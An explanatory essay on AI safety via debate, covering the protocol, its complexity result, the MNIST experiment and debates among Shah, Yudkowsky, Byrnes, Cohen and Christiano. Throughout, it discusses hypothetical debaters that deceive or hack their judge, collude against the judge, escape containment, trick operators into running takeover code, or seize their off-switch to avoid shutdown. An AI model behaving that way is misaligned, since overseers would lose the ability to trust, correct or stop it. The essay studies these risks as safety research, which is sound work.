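# Does AI safety via debate require superhuman debaters?

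## How debate works and what is in dispute

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on work that a human could not check unaided. Two AI debaters argue for their answers to a question. A judge, either a human or a weaker AI, reads the argument and picks a winner, which the training process rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Supporters hope that debate will expose errors the judge would have missed, so that the judge can supervise systems that know or understand more than the judge does. Critics reply that debaters able to do anything important would already be dangerous, and that nobody could rely on two such systems to check each other.

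### The problem

Developers of AI systems rely heavily on human judgement during training. For some tasks, such as labelling photographs, a person can show the system what to do, and the system learns to imitate them. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy to recognise when done well, such as a robot doing a backflip, an example given by Irving and colleagues. For these, a person compares attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system towards the ones the person prefers. Both methods fail once the person can no longer tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, mentions systems that act in computer security or coordinate large numbers of industrial robots, whose behaviour may be too complex for a human to follow.

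*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems adequately when their abilities may exceed what human evaluators can assess. One remedy is to have an AI point out flaws in a proposed answer. But the criticism may contain a mistake too subtle for the human to notice, and so may a criticism of that criticism. Debate extends this process by having two AI systems object to each other until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

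### The protocol

In its simplest form, a debate has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and a learning algorithm adjusts the debaters accordingly.

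The debaters' rewards are equal and opposite, which makes the game zero-sum, so neither debater can gain by helping the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided that this would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training process could apply, and the debaters might collude by making false statements that agree with each other.

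The debaters train by self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go and chess programs, in which a system improves by competing against itself. They can be two copies of one neural network, which keeps them equally strong. This matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Since human time is expensive, a second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most debates. After training, the developers can ask a question and take the answer without running a debate, provided the earlier debates have taught the system that false answers lose.

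Neither debater is told to lie, and both may defend the same answer. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and self-play should push both debaters towards it. They add that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may wrongly feel sure of the answer at each stage, so the debate continues until one debater expects no further statement to change the judge's mind and resigns. A debater that switches to Hawaii halfway through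 loses, because it has conceded that its original answer was not the best one.

### One path through a large argument

A numerical example shows why a short exchange might settle a long question. Suppose a ledger holds 1,024 figures, and the judge has time to look up only one. A debater claims that the figures add to 50,100, but the true total is 50,000.

The debater must now state a total for each half of the ledger, and the two must add up to 50,100. The true totals are 24,800 and 25,200, so at least one of the debater's numbers must be false. Suppose it gives 24,800 and 25,300. The opponent disputes the second half. The debater must then give totals for two blocks of 256 figures that add up to 25,300, and again at least one must be false. Ten halvings reduce the disputed block from 1,024 figures to one, which leaves the debater committed to a claim about a single entry, perhaps that it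 is 147. The judge checks the entry, finds 47, and awards the debate to the opponent.

If the original total had been correct, the debater could have given true subtotals at every step, and the final figure would have matched the ledger whichever halves the opponent chose. In either case, the judge only has to do simple addition and check one figure in the ledger. Longer ledgers add little work because a little over a million figures take only twenty halvings.

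The complete justification for the total is a tree of 2,047 claims, with the total at the top, the two half-totals below it, then four quarter-totals, and so on down to the 1,024 single figures. The judge follows one path from top to bottom. A random path would prove almost nothing, since it would catch a debater that had falsified one figure only one time in 1,024. The path in a debate is stronger evidence because an opponent with every reason to find the error chose it.

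That reasoning works only if the opponent knows which half is wrong. In a ledger, the opponent can find out by adding up the numbers. In a long scientific argument, it might know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues illustrate the halving method with a harder problem, counting the prime numbers up to a very large limit. If the limit has *n* binary digits, there are about 2ⁿ numbers to test, and the running time of even the best known algorithm grows exponentially with *n*. A debate needs about *n* halvings, after which the judge tests one number.

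The general version comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. This version replaces the human with an ideal judge, *H*, that makes no mistakes but has limited time. The number of steps it can take grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, *q*. Working alone, the judge can answer the class of problems called P. If a single AI supplies evidence, *x*, for the judge to check, it can also answer problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once found. The answer to such a problem is yes when there is some evidence that the judge accepts, written ∃x H(q, x).

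With an opponent, the first debater wins only if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning there is a statement *x* that the judge accepts whatever the opponent's reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, under the same kind of limit as the judge's time, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

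With two perfect debaters, a judge who could otherwise only check finished solutions could settle questions whose full solution is far too long for anyone to read. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call it only an analogy. They also point out that the halving method can check a simulation in which each step is fully determined by the last, but has a gap when the steps involve chance. A dishonest debater could then pick the random events so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is extremely improbable.

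### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper includes one small test with machines, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise a digit from only six of its non-black pixels, picked at random, and trained another on four. These networks then served as judges, without further training, while two debaters who could see the whole image chose the pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both named their digit at the start and took turns revealing pixels, and the debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. An image counted as an honest win only if the honest debater beat all nine possible false digits.

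| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its claim | Debate, liar bound to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

People usually quote the figures in the right-hand column. Part of the gain there comes from having the judge compare only the two digits under debate. In the middle column, the judge chooses among all ten digits, as it does when working alone, and the liar wins if the judge makes any wrong choice. The honest side still has an advantage, but a smaller one. Binding the liar to one claim matters because it stops the liar from adapting its story to the pixels already shown.

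Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater therefore could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

This was a proof of concept, and OpenAI described the experiments as quite preliminary. A search program chose the untrained debaters' moves by playing out 10,000 continuations per turn against the judge it had to convince, so the test measured whether honesty has an advantage under strong play, not whether training would produce honest debaters. The debaters saw more of the image than the judge but did not reason better, which Irving and colleagues describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They also played an informal game in which two people described a photograph of a cat or a dog to a human judge who could not see it, and the honest player usually won. Later experiments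 with AI judges have had mixed results; in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made one AI model a more accurate judge and seemed to make another less accurate.

### Doubts about human judges

Unlike a pixel classifier, people have prior convictions, so Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion agrees with what one already thinks. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges. The complexity result implies that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' strength limits the method, but it is unknown whether humans are above that threshold.

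A separate worry is that the judge may not understand the arguments. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow the dispute to a single inference whose terms the judge doesn't understand. A person can sometimes check such a step from its form alone. For example, if all blickets are daxes and this is a blicket, then this is a dax. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. They think a debate that ends in an honest admission that the question is too hard does little damage, but a successful lie could be disastrous.

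Some judgements are also harder to narrow to a single point than the ledger is. A doctor may base a diagnosis on many weak signs, and a debate that focuses on one of them could miss how strong the evidence is when taken together. It is easy to check how the signs combine if their weights simply add, but often they don't. Arguments that use concepts or methods of reasoning the judge lacks are harder still. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, and Irving and colleagues concede that this might be impossible.

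Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent pessimist about AI, took the point further in a comment under *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. His argument concerns search, which here means generating candidate thoughts or plans, rating them against a goal and keeping the best. He wrote that human judgement of arguments developed under pressure from human persuaders, and that a system that searches much harder than those persuaders could for statements people rate highly will find ones that exploit the faults in that judgement. Ngo agreed. He hoped that debate would let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments and would break down only after it had helped to find a better method, but he had no strong view on whether it would.

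### Three meanings of "superhuman"

Whether debate requires superhuman debaters depends on what "superhuman" means. In the weakest sense, the debater is **ahead of the judge** on the question being debated, as an expert witness is ahead of a jury, or as a debater that has read a ledger is ahead of a judge who has not. In a stronger sense, the debater performs **better than the best human experts** at the task. In the strongest sense, it uses **concepts no human has**. A debater could be superhuman in the second sense without being so in the third, just as a calculator beats every mathematician at long multiplication using only ideas that mathematicians understand.

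Debate requires only that the debaters have an advantage over the judge, since otherwise the judge would have little to learn from them. The MNIST debaters' advantage was access to an image that any literate person could have read. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common test of methods like debate, called sandwiching, in which researchers see whether a non-expert supervising an AI can match a human expert. That test does not require a debater better than the expert.

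Irving and colleagues wanted a way to train systems more capable than humans, and OpenAI's post describes future debaters that do things people cannot directly comprehend. The dispute is over whether debaters must be superhuman in either of these senses to be useful, and whether the judge could still control them if they were.

### The dispute

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), published by MIRI, records an online conversation from 13 November 2021 in which the disagreement became specific. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher more hopeful than Yudkowsky, proposed a stripped-down version of the protocol in which copies of one network debate each other. They would start with mathematical theorems and questions of fact, and work up to the question of what to do next to carry out a pivotal act, an action large enough to end the danger from other, careless AI developers. Yudkowsky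 judges proposals by whether they would make such an act possible, because he expects that without one, somebody else will eventually build a system that destroys the world.

Their exchange raises three questions. One is whether a human judge can follow the argument if debaters must invent new concepts to do important work. Yudkowsky observed that a person trying to explain the orbits of the planets before calculus existed would have to invent calculus.

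Another question is whether training a system to search well for winning arguments tends to give it dangerous goals. Yudkowsky holds that a system would invent such a tool by searching for whatever serves a goal. Shah was willing to grant that a powerful system would work this way, but he asked why the search would serve a misaligned goal, one the system's developers did not intend.

The last dispute is about whether a judge can rely on two AI debaters to remain opponents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) attributes the safety of debate to two adversaries exposing each other's errors, which leaves the judge less to do. Yudkowsky asked what the humans should do if each AI reported that the other's plan was murderous. Shah replied that, if the training had generalised perfectly, there should be a tree of argument that justified the plan in terms a human could understand.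 He also worried, though he was not sure the worry made sense, that a clever debater might notice it was playing against a copy of itself and decline to compete.

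## The case that debaters able to do useful work are already dangerous

Yudkowsky's main objection to debate is that any system able to produce new science must do the kind of thinking that makes it dangerous, and that having it argue before a judge does not change that thinking. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the human brain learns, reached a similar conclusion in a different way and later withdrew part of it.

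### What the debates would have to produce

Yudkowsky starts from the need for a pivotal act. He suggested that by the final stage of training, the debaters might be arguing about a plan in which people would email a DNA sequence to some address, wait for proteins to be delivered, and mix them in cold salt water. This would be an early step towards building molecular-scale machines. Shah agreed that the final stage could look like that.

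Yudkowsky compared a safely weak system that does world-saving work to "nonwet water". He thinks that people who expect safe help from AI tend to imagine an AI handing over complete recipes for molecular machines when asked how powerful the help will be, but one giving a mathematician a hint about a proof when asked how safe it will be. He accepts that the hint is safe but doesn't think it would save anyone. When Shah mentioned help with literature reviews, Yudkowsky answered that if those could prevent extinction, people should already be spending at least $50 million on them.

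In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claims that current techniques are not on course to meet even that standard.

This first step relies on Yudkowsky's forecast of what will happen without a pivotal act, which he did not defend in the exchange about debate. Anyone who expects a slower or better coordinated future can value debaters that do much less. Shah, for instance, hoped for AI tools that would label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand. Yudkowsky had thought of similar tools, but he expected them to provide better evidence that a system was planning to kill people without providing a way to stop it.

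### How people do science

Shah and Yudkowsky had discussed for some time whether text-trained models would ever reach the necessary level, which Yudkowsky doubted. Shah then asked what would go wrong with debate if the training generalised as well as anyone could hope. Yudkowsky answered by describing how a person comes to write something new about science.

The person thinks of several hypotheses that might explain the data, notices where each one fails, and adjusts it until the errors go away. This is a kind of engineering in which the product is an idea and the goal is good prediction. In the example of the planets' orbits, the person develops calculus along the way and keeps it as a mental tool for building further explanations.

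The person might start from the goal and ask what force could make a planet move in an ellipse, which Yudkowsky calls backchaining. They might also start from a hypothesis, such as that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance, and work out what path would follow, which he calls forward chaining. He asked Shah whether an AI that matched human scientists would contain "a little goal-oriented mind" that works the same way, or would get the same results by some other means.

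He argued that a system that can predict what people write about multiplication must have learned something that multiplies. By the same reasoning, a system that can predict or produce good scientific argument about an unsolved problem must have learned something that does science. Even if its developers rewarded it only for predicting text or winning debates, it would still need an internal process that works out, for example, how the planets move.

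The comparison with multiplication gives good reason to think that the system does the work, but little reason to think that it does the work as a person would. A pocket calculator multiplies without using the method that children learn at school. Yudkowsky's argument that an artificial scientist must pursue goals internally relied on the human example and on the absence of a worked-out alternative. He allowed that there might be a way to make such predictions without being goal-oriented, but he doubted that anyone had found one, or that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, would happen to produce one.

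He compared optimists about alignment to alchemists who hope for one metal that shines like gold, matches steel for hardness and heals itself the way living tissue does. Someone who knows nothing about the structure of metals can imagine any combination of these properties. In his view, people do the same when they imagine a system with a scientist's abilities but none of the goal-directed thought that produces them. Shah granted the point about goal-directed thought, so they did not argue about it for long.

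### Reinforcement learning on thoughts

Byrnes argues more fully that discovery requires goals in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, where he compares building up an understanding of a subject to learning to win a video game.

Byrnes compares thinking to a game in which each move opens up further moves, and the player often learns only much later which early ones were good. A move in thinking might be to ask whether two things are analogous, or whether a pattern holds more generally, and each such thought leads to others. With ten options at each step, there are a trillion different lines of thought twelve steps long. A system that chose among them at random would almost never find a useful new concept, so it has to learn by trial and error which ways of thinking work.

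Byrnes calls this "RL-on-thoughts", meaning reinforcement learning that acts on what a system thinks next as well as on what it outputs. People do it too. Someone lying still in bed can find a thought rewarding or unpleasant, and can come to see a familiar subject differently.

To illustrate the abilities this would require, he describes an AI that assists the inventor of a microscope. The AI might notice that lenses have something to do with symplectic transformations, a topic in advanced mathematics, and set itself the temporary goal of understanding them. It might reread a linear algebra textbook because it expects that to help. It would also need to learn which of its habits of thought tend to lead to understanding.

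Byrnes then argues that the same abilities would lead the AI to seize control of its off-switch. The AI cannot finish learning about lenses if someone switches it off. If it can set subgoals and plan for them, it can work out that controlling the switch would help, devise a clever plan to gain control, and carry it out. He concludes that RL-on-thoughts is "both necessary and dangerous".

Byrnes gives much more support for "necessary" than for "dangerous". The size of the search is a strong reason to expect a system that invents concepts to learn how to direct its own thinking. Vanessa Kosoy, the researcher he was answering, agreed with this point and said she was already trying to describe such systems mathematically, but she denied that it undermined her approach. The off-switch example further assumes that the AI considers actions outside the subject it is studying and has no other aim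 that weighs against taking them. Byrnes thinks this would happen by default, but he labels his confidence in the whole piece as low.

Yudkowsky does not use the term RL-on-thoughts, but Byrnes guessed that Yudkowsky would accept the idea or something close to it. Byrnes thought they both had much the same objection to debate.

### Why goal-directed thought would be dangerous

Yudkowsky used MuZero as an example of the danger. MuZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns to play games by planning ahead. If it learned to play *Super Mario Bros.*, it would stamp on the small creatures called Goombas because they were in its way. He said that a more capable program acting in the real world would remove people for the same reason. It would have to learn what a person is, but it could do this without becoming hostile.

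His colleague Nate Soares had earlier used the example of sending a laser beam across a room without letting fog scatter it. A good enough planner will look for anything that might put fog in the beam's path. If people might fill the room with fog, its plan will include stopping them, even without a separate instruction to interfere with people.

Yudkowsky argues that limiting the system to words would not help much. If people could save the world by carrying out its plans, then carrying out a plan aimed at the wrong goal could do great harm. He considers a system nearly useless if its plans are too weak to save the world. A superintelligent planner with the wrong goal could also choose a plan that looks good to the people reading it but serves its own ends.

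The argument so far depends on the planner having a misaligned goal. Soares said he would consider the alignment problem mostly solved if someone gave him a powerful system that only produced plans for reaching a given goal and stayed open to human correction. He said the hard part was aiming the system. Shah objected that describing what a system would do with a misaligned goal cannot explain why it has one.

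He had also asked why human scientists do not try to take over the world to do better science. Yudkowsky offered what he called dumb answers. He said that most people are not clever enough to have the option, and that Francis Bacon, who was clever enough to invent the idea of science, did want to use it to take over the world. He added that societies with more engineering took over large parts of the world from societies with less. These replies suggest that scientific ability brings power, but they do not show that doing science makes anyone want to use that power. Shah pointed out that people pursue scientific goals for the sake of other things they care about.

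Yudkowsky returned to the missing step after the conversation and gave two reasons to expect misaligned aims. One is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, but it gave them many other desires rather than a desire to do that for its own sake. Those desires led people to pass on their genes in the conditions in which their ancestors lived. Humans now build Moon rockets without much thought for how many descendants they will have. Their abilities carried over to new conditions much better than the link between their desires and passing on their genes. Yudkowsky expects AI systems, similarly, to stay skilled at planning in unfamiliar situations while their aims diverge from the ones their developers wanted.

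Yudkowsky's other reason is that people who rate an AI's work make systematic mistakes, such as treating a loss differently from a gain of the same size. A system that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that exploiting these mistakes works, and so does taking control of the rating process. Training it on more of the same ratings would not help, because what it learned would be accurate. Applied to debate, this implies that a debater whose goal was exactly to win the judge's verdict would count deceiving the judge as a success. An opponent is supposed to prevent this by exposing the deception, but Yudkowsky did not discuss opponents when he gave this reason.

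The evolutionary argument relies on a single case, and training an AI differs from natural selection in many ways. The argument about ratings is more direct, because the errors it describes are well known. Neither argument shows how often training would produce an aim bad enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes had already considered debate in 2021, in a survey of ways to control an AI with general abilities like a person's. He had in mind a system that uses model-based reinforcement learning, meaning it learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan for whatever it has learned to value. He thought that rewarding such a system for winning debates would probably lead it to try to win by any means necessary, including hacking into its opponent or the judge, or escaping the computer environment meant to contain it.

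Byrnes saw some hope that two equally capable debaters would keep each other in check, but did not think anyone could rely on it. The systems would keep learning as they ran, so one might devise a plan the other did not anticipate. In computer security, attackers have usually had the advantage over defenders. Training is also an imprecise way to give a system a goal, so the debaters' goals might not be exactly opposed. If both came to seek the signal that announces a win, they could hack the judge together and share it. He concluded that other approaches were more promising and decided not to spend time on debate for now.

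When MIRI published the conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky, Byrnes turned this view into a dilemma in which debate fails either way. If the debaters are trying to win in a way that involves planning or RL-on-thoughts, they will in all likelihood think of breaking out and attacking the judge or each other. If they are not, they will not be capable enough to do anything pivotal.

Shah replied that people are very capable without trying to win in such an extreme sense, and Byrnes then conceded that he had offered a false dichotomy. A debater could plan well enough to be capable but not attack the judge, because it would aim to win while respecting the spirit of the rules.

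He kept a weaker claim. He held that a sufficiently capable AI has to be trying to do something, and that if the simplest form of debate training produces such an AI, it will most likely be trying to win the debate or do something else with similarly destructive consequences. He left open whether "most likely" meant 80% or 99.9%, and whether developers could make this outcome much less likely by adding training meant specifically to shape the system's motives. He was not convinced that disaster was nearly certain, but he thought nobody had a plan that justified confidence.

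The concession matters because the original dilemma would have ruled out debate altogether. The weaker claim concerns only what one simple version of the training would probably produce, and a better version might produce something else.

### The argument from reward

Byrnes supported the weaker claim by comparing debate training with the way rewards shape people. The human brain has innate social rewards, which help explain why most people care about others and want to fit in. It has no reward tied to whether pebbles on a pavement lie an even or odd number of centimetres apart, and almost nobody cares about that unless it matters for something else.

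Simple debate training rewards winning. Taking over the world earns no reward in itself and brings no penalty. Byrnes therefore expects a debater to be indifferent to taking over the world, except where doing so would help it get something it values. The debater will value some aspect of winning, and which aspect will depend partly on chance.

He thought it more than 50% likely that the debater could get more of this by taking over the world. He said he might go as high as 80% or 90% before he would have to admit that he didn't know, and that he had no especially strong opinion on the matter.

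Byrnes supports the claim about indifference with an argument. A reward that never depends on whether a system seizes power gives the system no direct reason to avoid doing so. But his percentages are judgements about a kind of system that nobody had built, and he did not calculate them. They also depend on the assumption that the debater's values come mainly from the debate reward. The comparison with the pebbles would be weaker if the debater started out with dispositions learned from human writing, or if its developers penalised attempts to gain power.

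### Four ways to answer a slogan

The same discussion turned to what it means for a debater to be "trying" to win. Shah had been using the word in a strong sense that included taking over the world to win. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked him to imagine a televised debate about gun control with a $1,000 prize, in which an opponent says that guns don't kill people, people do. Bensinger described four ways a speaker might respond.

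1. The speaker has heard the slogan many times, gets angry and blurts out that it is nonsense.
2. The speaker remembers the prize, calms down and looks for a reply that will persuade a conservative judge. One idea sounds awkward, and another would help the opponent. The speaker settles on the common-sense point that giving people more firepower makes it easier for them to kill.
3. The speaker wonders why $1,000 should matter when the programme is going out live, and thinks about using the airtime to advertise a business or making a deal with the opponent or the producers.
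4. The speaker ignores the question and the prize, being busy building a Dyson swarm, a huge array of collectors around the Sun, to gather energy for a grand plan for the future.

Bensinger argued that these responses lie on a continuum. The speaker who wants the prize, the one who hijacks the programme and the one who builds the swarm all consider possible actions and choose according to what they want. They differ in how many kinds of action they consider and how well they search among them. Even the angry speaker's brain has to search a little to find something angry to say.

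Developers would like a debater that behaves like a speaker carefully choosing a reply. Bensinger argued that the same search process, if allowed to range more widely, would lead the debater to make deals or attack the judge. He asked how anyone would limit the range or quality of the search. He thought such limits would probably make the answers much worse, though perhaps still good enough to produce molecular machines. Relying on reflexes alone seemed hopeless to him, because a system that does new scientific work must be searching intelligently somewhere.

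Shah agreed that the cases form a continuum from reflexes to grand plans but did not see why a useful debater had to be near the grand-plan end. Another participant in the discussion replied that trying as people ordinarily do is not enough. A person already thinks like the speaker who wants the prize, yet no single person can set up a stable worldwide system for regulating AI or do alignment research better than every human researcher. The participant concluded that an AI able to do either must contain a more powerful search than a person does, and that systems move towards grand plans as they become more powerful.

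One person's reasoning is not enough for a pivotal act, as Shah agreed, but an AI with better reasoning would not necessarily consider more kinds of action. A thousand AI researchers, each no cleverer than a good human one, might achieve more than any individual could. A chess program searches far more moves than any human player, but it considers only legal ones. However, it keeps to legal moves because its programmers wrote the rules into it. Nobody can write a complete list of the legal moves in science, and a system that understands the world well enough to design new machines may also understand that its judge is a person whom it could bribe or deceive. Bensinger's continuum makes this danger easy to imagine, but it does not show that greater ability must push a system along it.

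### Which AI systems the argument covers

Byrnes later distinguished more sharply between today's language models and the systems he fears most. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that current models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing. In his partly invented example, a model asked for a difficult mathematical proof might have a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing it before any training. Learning to predict human text might raise the chance to 0.1%, training on feedback about its answers to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. The last two stages make the model far more useful, but imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten in the improvement.

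Byrnes thinks the friendly behaviour of current models is mostly genuine, because a system that imitates people also picks up much of their decency. He expects a different kind of AI to replace them, one that works more like a brain and gets its abilities from reinforcement learning alone. Such a system could learn from watching people that queueing gets them ice cream, without wanting any itself. It could likewise learn all about kindness without becoming kind. He expects it to treat people ruthlessly unless its designers find a reward that makes it value kindness for its own sake, and he is working on that problem. He also argues that using AIs to help supervise such systems is unlikely to work.

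A debater built from a language model would start with habits copied from human writing, and debate training would then reward it for winning. Byrnes warns that reinforcement learning on checkable problems favours success by whatever means, and he mentions users' reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Debate training could have the same effect, though its reward would depend on a judge's verdict instead of a checkable answer. His argument from reward is therefore stronger for a debater that gained most of its ability from debate training than for one that relies mainly on what it learned from human writing.

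## The case that debate can do its work before debaters become dangerous

Byrnes's concession implies that a debater could be capable enough to be useful yet never think of attacking its judge. Shah thinks developers might get the work they need from such debaters, even with the simplest form of debate. Paul Christiano, who helped to propose debate in 2018, argues that honest systems can restrain malicious ones of similar capability. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have set out what would have to be true for debate to make an AI system that does research safe to use where no single mistake does much harm.

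### Shah's capability window

Shah accepts that a capable AI must plan. But a good planner is dangerous only if its plans serve a bad aim, and in his exchange with Yudkowsky, Shah questioned whether training would produce such an aim. He imagined developers showing an AI a tweet or an email, having it write a reply, and asking the user whether the reply was good. They would repeat this across a wide range of situations in which the AI was too weak to harm or fool anyone. What it learned might then guide it on very different tasks, such as designing molecular machines.

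Yudkowsky objected that the later tasks, and even the AI's own thoughts, would be unlike anything in its training. Shah answered that a change of conditions is not by itself a reason to expect failure, since a robot that has driven only blue cars will not necessarily drive red ones badly. Yudkowsky agreed that learning sometimes carries over, but he expected that skill at planning would carry over and willingness to accept correction would not. Shah did not see why Yudkowsky was so sure. He called his own example a scenario he could not prove unsafe, though he did not strongly believe it was safe.

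Shah also finds it plausible that most gains in AI ability will come from searching better within one range of actions, as a chess program does, rather than from moving along Bensinger's continuum towards grand plans. He gave the example of a person who reaches into a transparent pipe for a sandwich without comparing plans. He had seen a video suggesting that some monkeys have to experiment first, though he did not know whether that was true. If much of intelligence is well-tuned intuition like this, an AI could become much more intelligent before it considered bribing a judge.

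Shah combined these ideas in a scenario of how things might go well. Developers keep making AI systems more capable and train them with plain debate, without tools for inspecting the networks. The systems learn to look for good replies but do not form grand plans for the world. Before they start forming such plans, they become able to set up a stable system for regulating AI, or to do alignment research better than any human and find a solution that people have good reason to trust. Shah thought the resulting world would look more like a collection of AI services than a single superintelligence able to dominate everyone.

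The story applies to systems in a capability window, where they are useful enough to matter but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. Shah made no claim about more capable systems. He said that with unlimited computing power, people could run AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable account of the world before it acts, and they would die immediately.

Some useful work might need only an AI near the bottom of the window. Besides tools that label the parts of a neural network, Shah suggested an AI that rewrites a network as readable code, and another that searches for inputs on which a system would behave badly. Developers could then train the system on those inputs. He thought an AI could know a great deal about networks and human concepts without being very general or planning much. Yudkowsky expected about one in twenty such ideas to work and did not think a few successes would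 be enough.

Shah claimed only that current knowledge did not rule out his story, not that it would come true. He found a 50% chance of doom within the story plausible and said he might put it at 30%, but he called that figure very unstable. He agreed with Byrnes that nobody had a plan that justified confidence, and he thought it would be shameful for humanity to accept even a 5% existential risk in this way. But he rejected Yudkowsky's certainty that plain debate would fail.

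His main evidence was the point he had made to Byrnes, that people are capable without such extreme aims. Yudkowsky's remark that most people never have the option of pursuing them weakens this evidence. But the opposing claim, that greater ability must bring ever wider planning, was not supported by measurements either.

In a later discussion, Shah said that he usually thinks about scaling methods like debate until AI makes humans obsolete, not all the way to superintelligence. He added that the methods might plausibly scale to superintelligence if powerful AI systems eventually took over as judges. A critic worried that debate could raise risk by convincing careful engineers and officials that it worked when it did not, which would weaken support for stronger measures. Shah replied that by the same reasoning, most safety work in other fields, such as seat belts, would have done harm. The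 critic answered that people can build AI without understanding it and might not be able to recover from a single failure. Shah thought stronger measures would be good but doubted they were feasible.

The story requires debaters that are better than the best human experts, at least at alignment research. They would need concepts that no human has only if alignment research turns out to require them.

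### Must debate be competitive to be safe?

In *The “AI Debate” Debate* (2020), Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, argued that the risk of a debater taking over the world depends on how far ahead it looks. His main fear was that a debater would trick the human operator into running code that took over the world, replaced the operator and settled the debate in that debater's favour. Suppose a chatbot prints one word at a time and the operator types a response after each. If the chatbot cares only about the next response, it has no reason to begin a long scheme. If it cares about the next million responses, Cohen thought it very likely to take over the world in order to control them. He did not rule out a takeover by a chatbot that cares about the next thousand.

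Developers could therefore begin with very short horizons and lengthen them until debates became just useful, which Cohen called the tiptoe approach. It works only if debates become useful before they become dangerous. The horizons at which each happens might vary by topic, and a debate about how to stop bad actors from releasing dangerous AI could be especially risky. Cohen agreed that a chatbot looking one response ahead and printing one word would be useless. Another commenter pointed out that a chatbot that could print unlimited text might be dangerous even at that horizon.

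Cohen preferred to put the judge in a sealed room and end the debate as soon as the judge left. A debater would then gain nothing by persuading the judge to go out and run its code, because the verdict would already be decided. Developers could try debate, adjust it, and give up if it never worked. Cohen was not much concerned that judges might fail to follow arguments far above their level, since that would waste time but not kill anyone. However, a debater with some longer-term aim beyond the verdict would still want the judge to carry its code outside.

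Christiano replied that research at that stage was meant to discover which approaches might work, so whether debate would be useful mattered as much as whether it would be safe. Cohen conceded this. Christiano also doubted that debate could be safe without being roughly competitive, meaning that its honest answers were about as good as a malicious system's. People could use answers that good to stop the malicious system from causing trouble. With worse answers, they would be no better off than a human trying to supervise a much cleverer AI directly.

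Christiano thought that if a developer's AI could easily kill the developer to win a debate, someone else's AI would probably have killed the developer already to take their money. On this view, a safe but uncompetitive method helps only a developer with a very large lead. Cohen thought such a lead was likely. He expected at least a few months, and perhaps more than a year, in which only one or two teams had an AI that could kill everyone and nobody else's was better than an unskilled person at causing harm undetected. During that time, a carefully restricted AI might be useful even though an unrestricted one would be stronger. Christiano expected very valuable systems to be widespread long before any team had that capability. Cohen then became less confident and said that researchers should prepare separate plans for each possibility.

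The malicious system might also be the one in training. Christiano argued that even if there were only one AI project on Earth, an overseer would have to be capable enough to understand what a treacherous system was doing. Debate relies on aligned systems to guide the training of others. If the aligned systems fall behind, he said, training will eventually produce a system that kills its developers.

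Cohen pointed out that an overseer could be as capable as the system it watched even if both were weaker than the best AI elsewhere. Christiano answered that developers would then have to hold back the system in training so that it did not overpower its overseer, and that it was unclear how to keep that arrangement stable. Cohen also wondered whether developers could build an agent that was not inclined to treachery, which would make a capable overseer less important.

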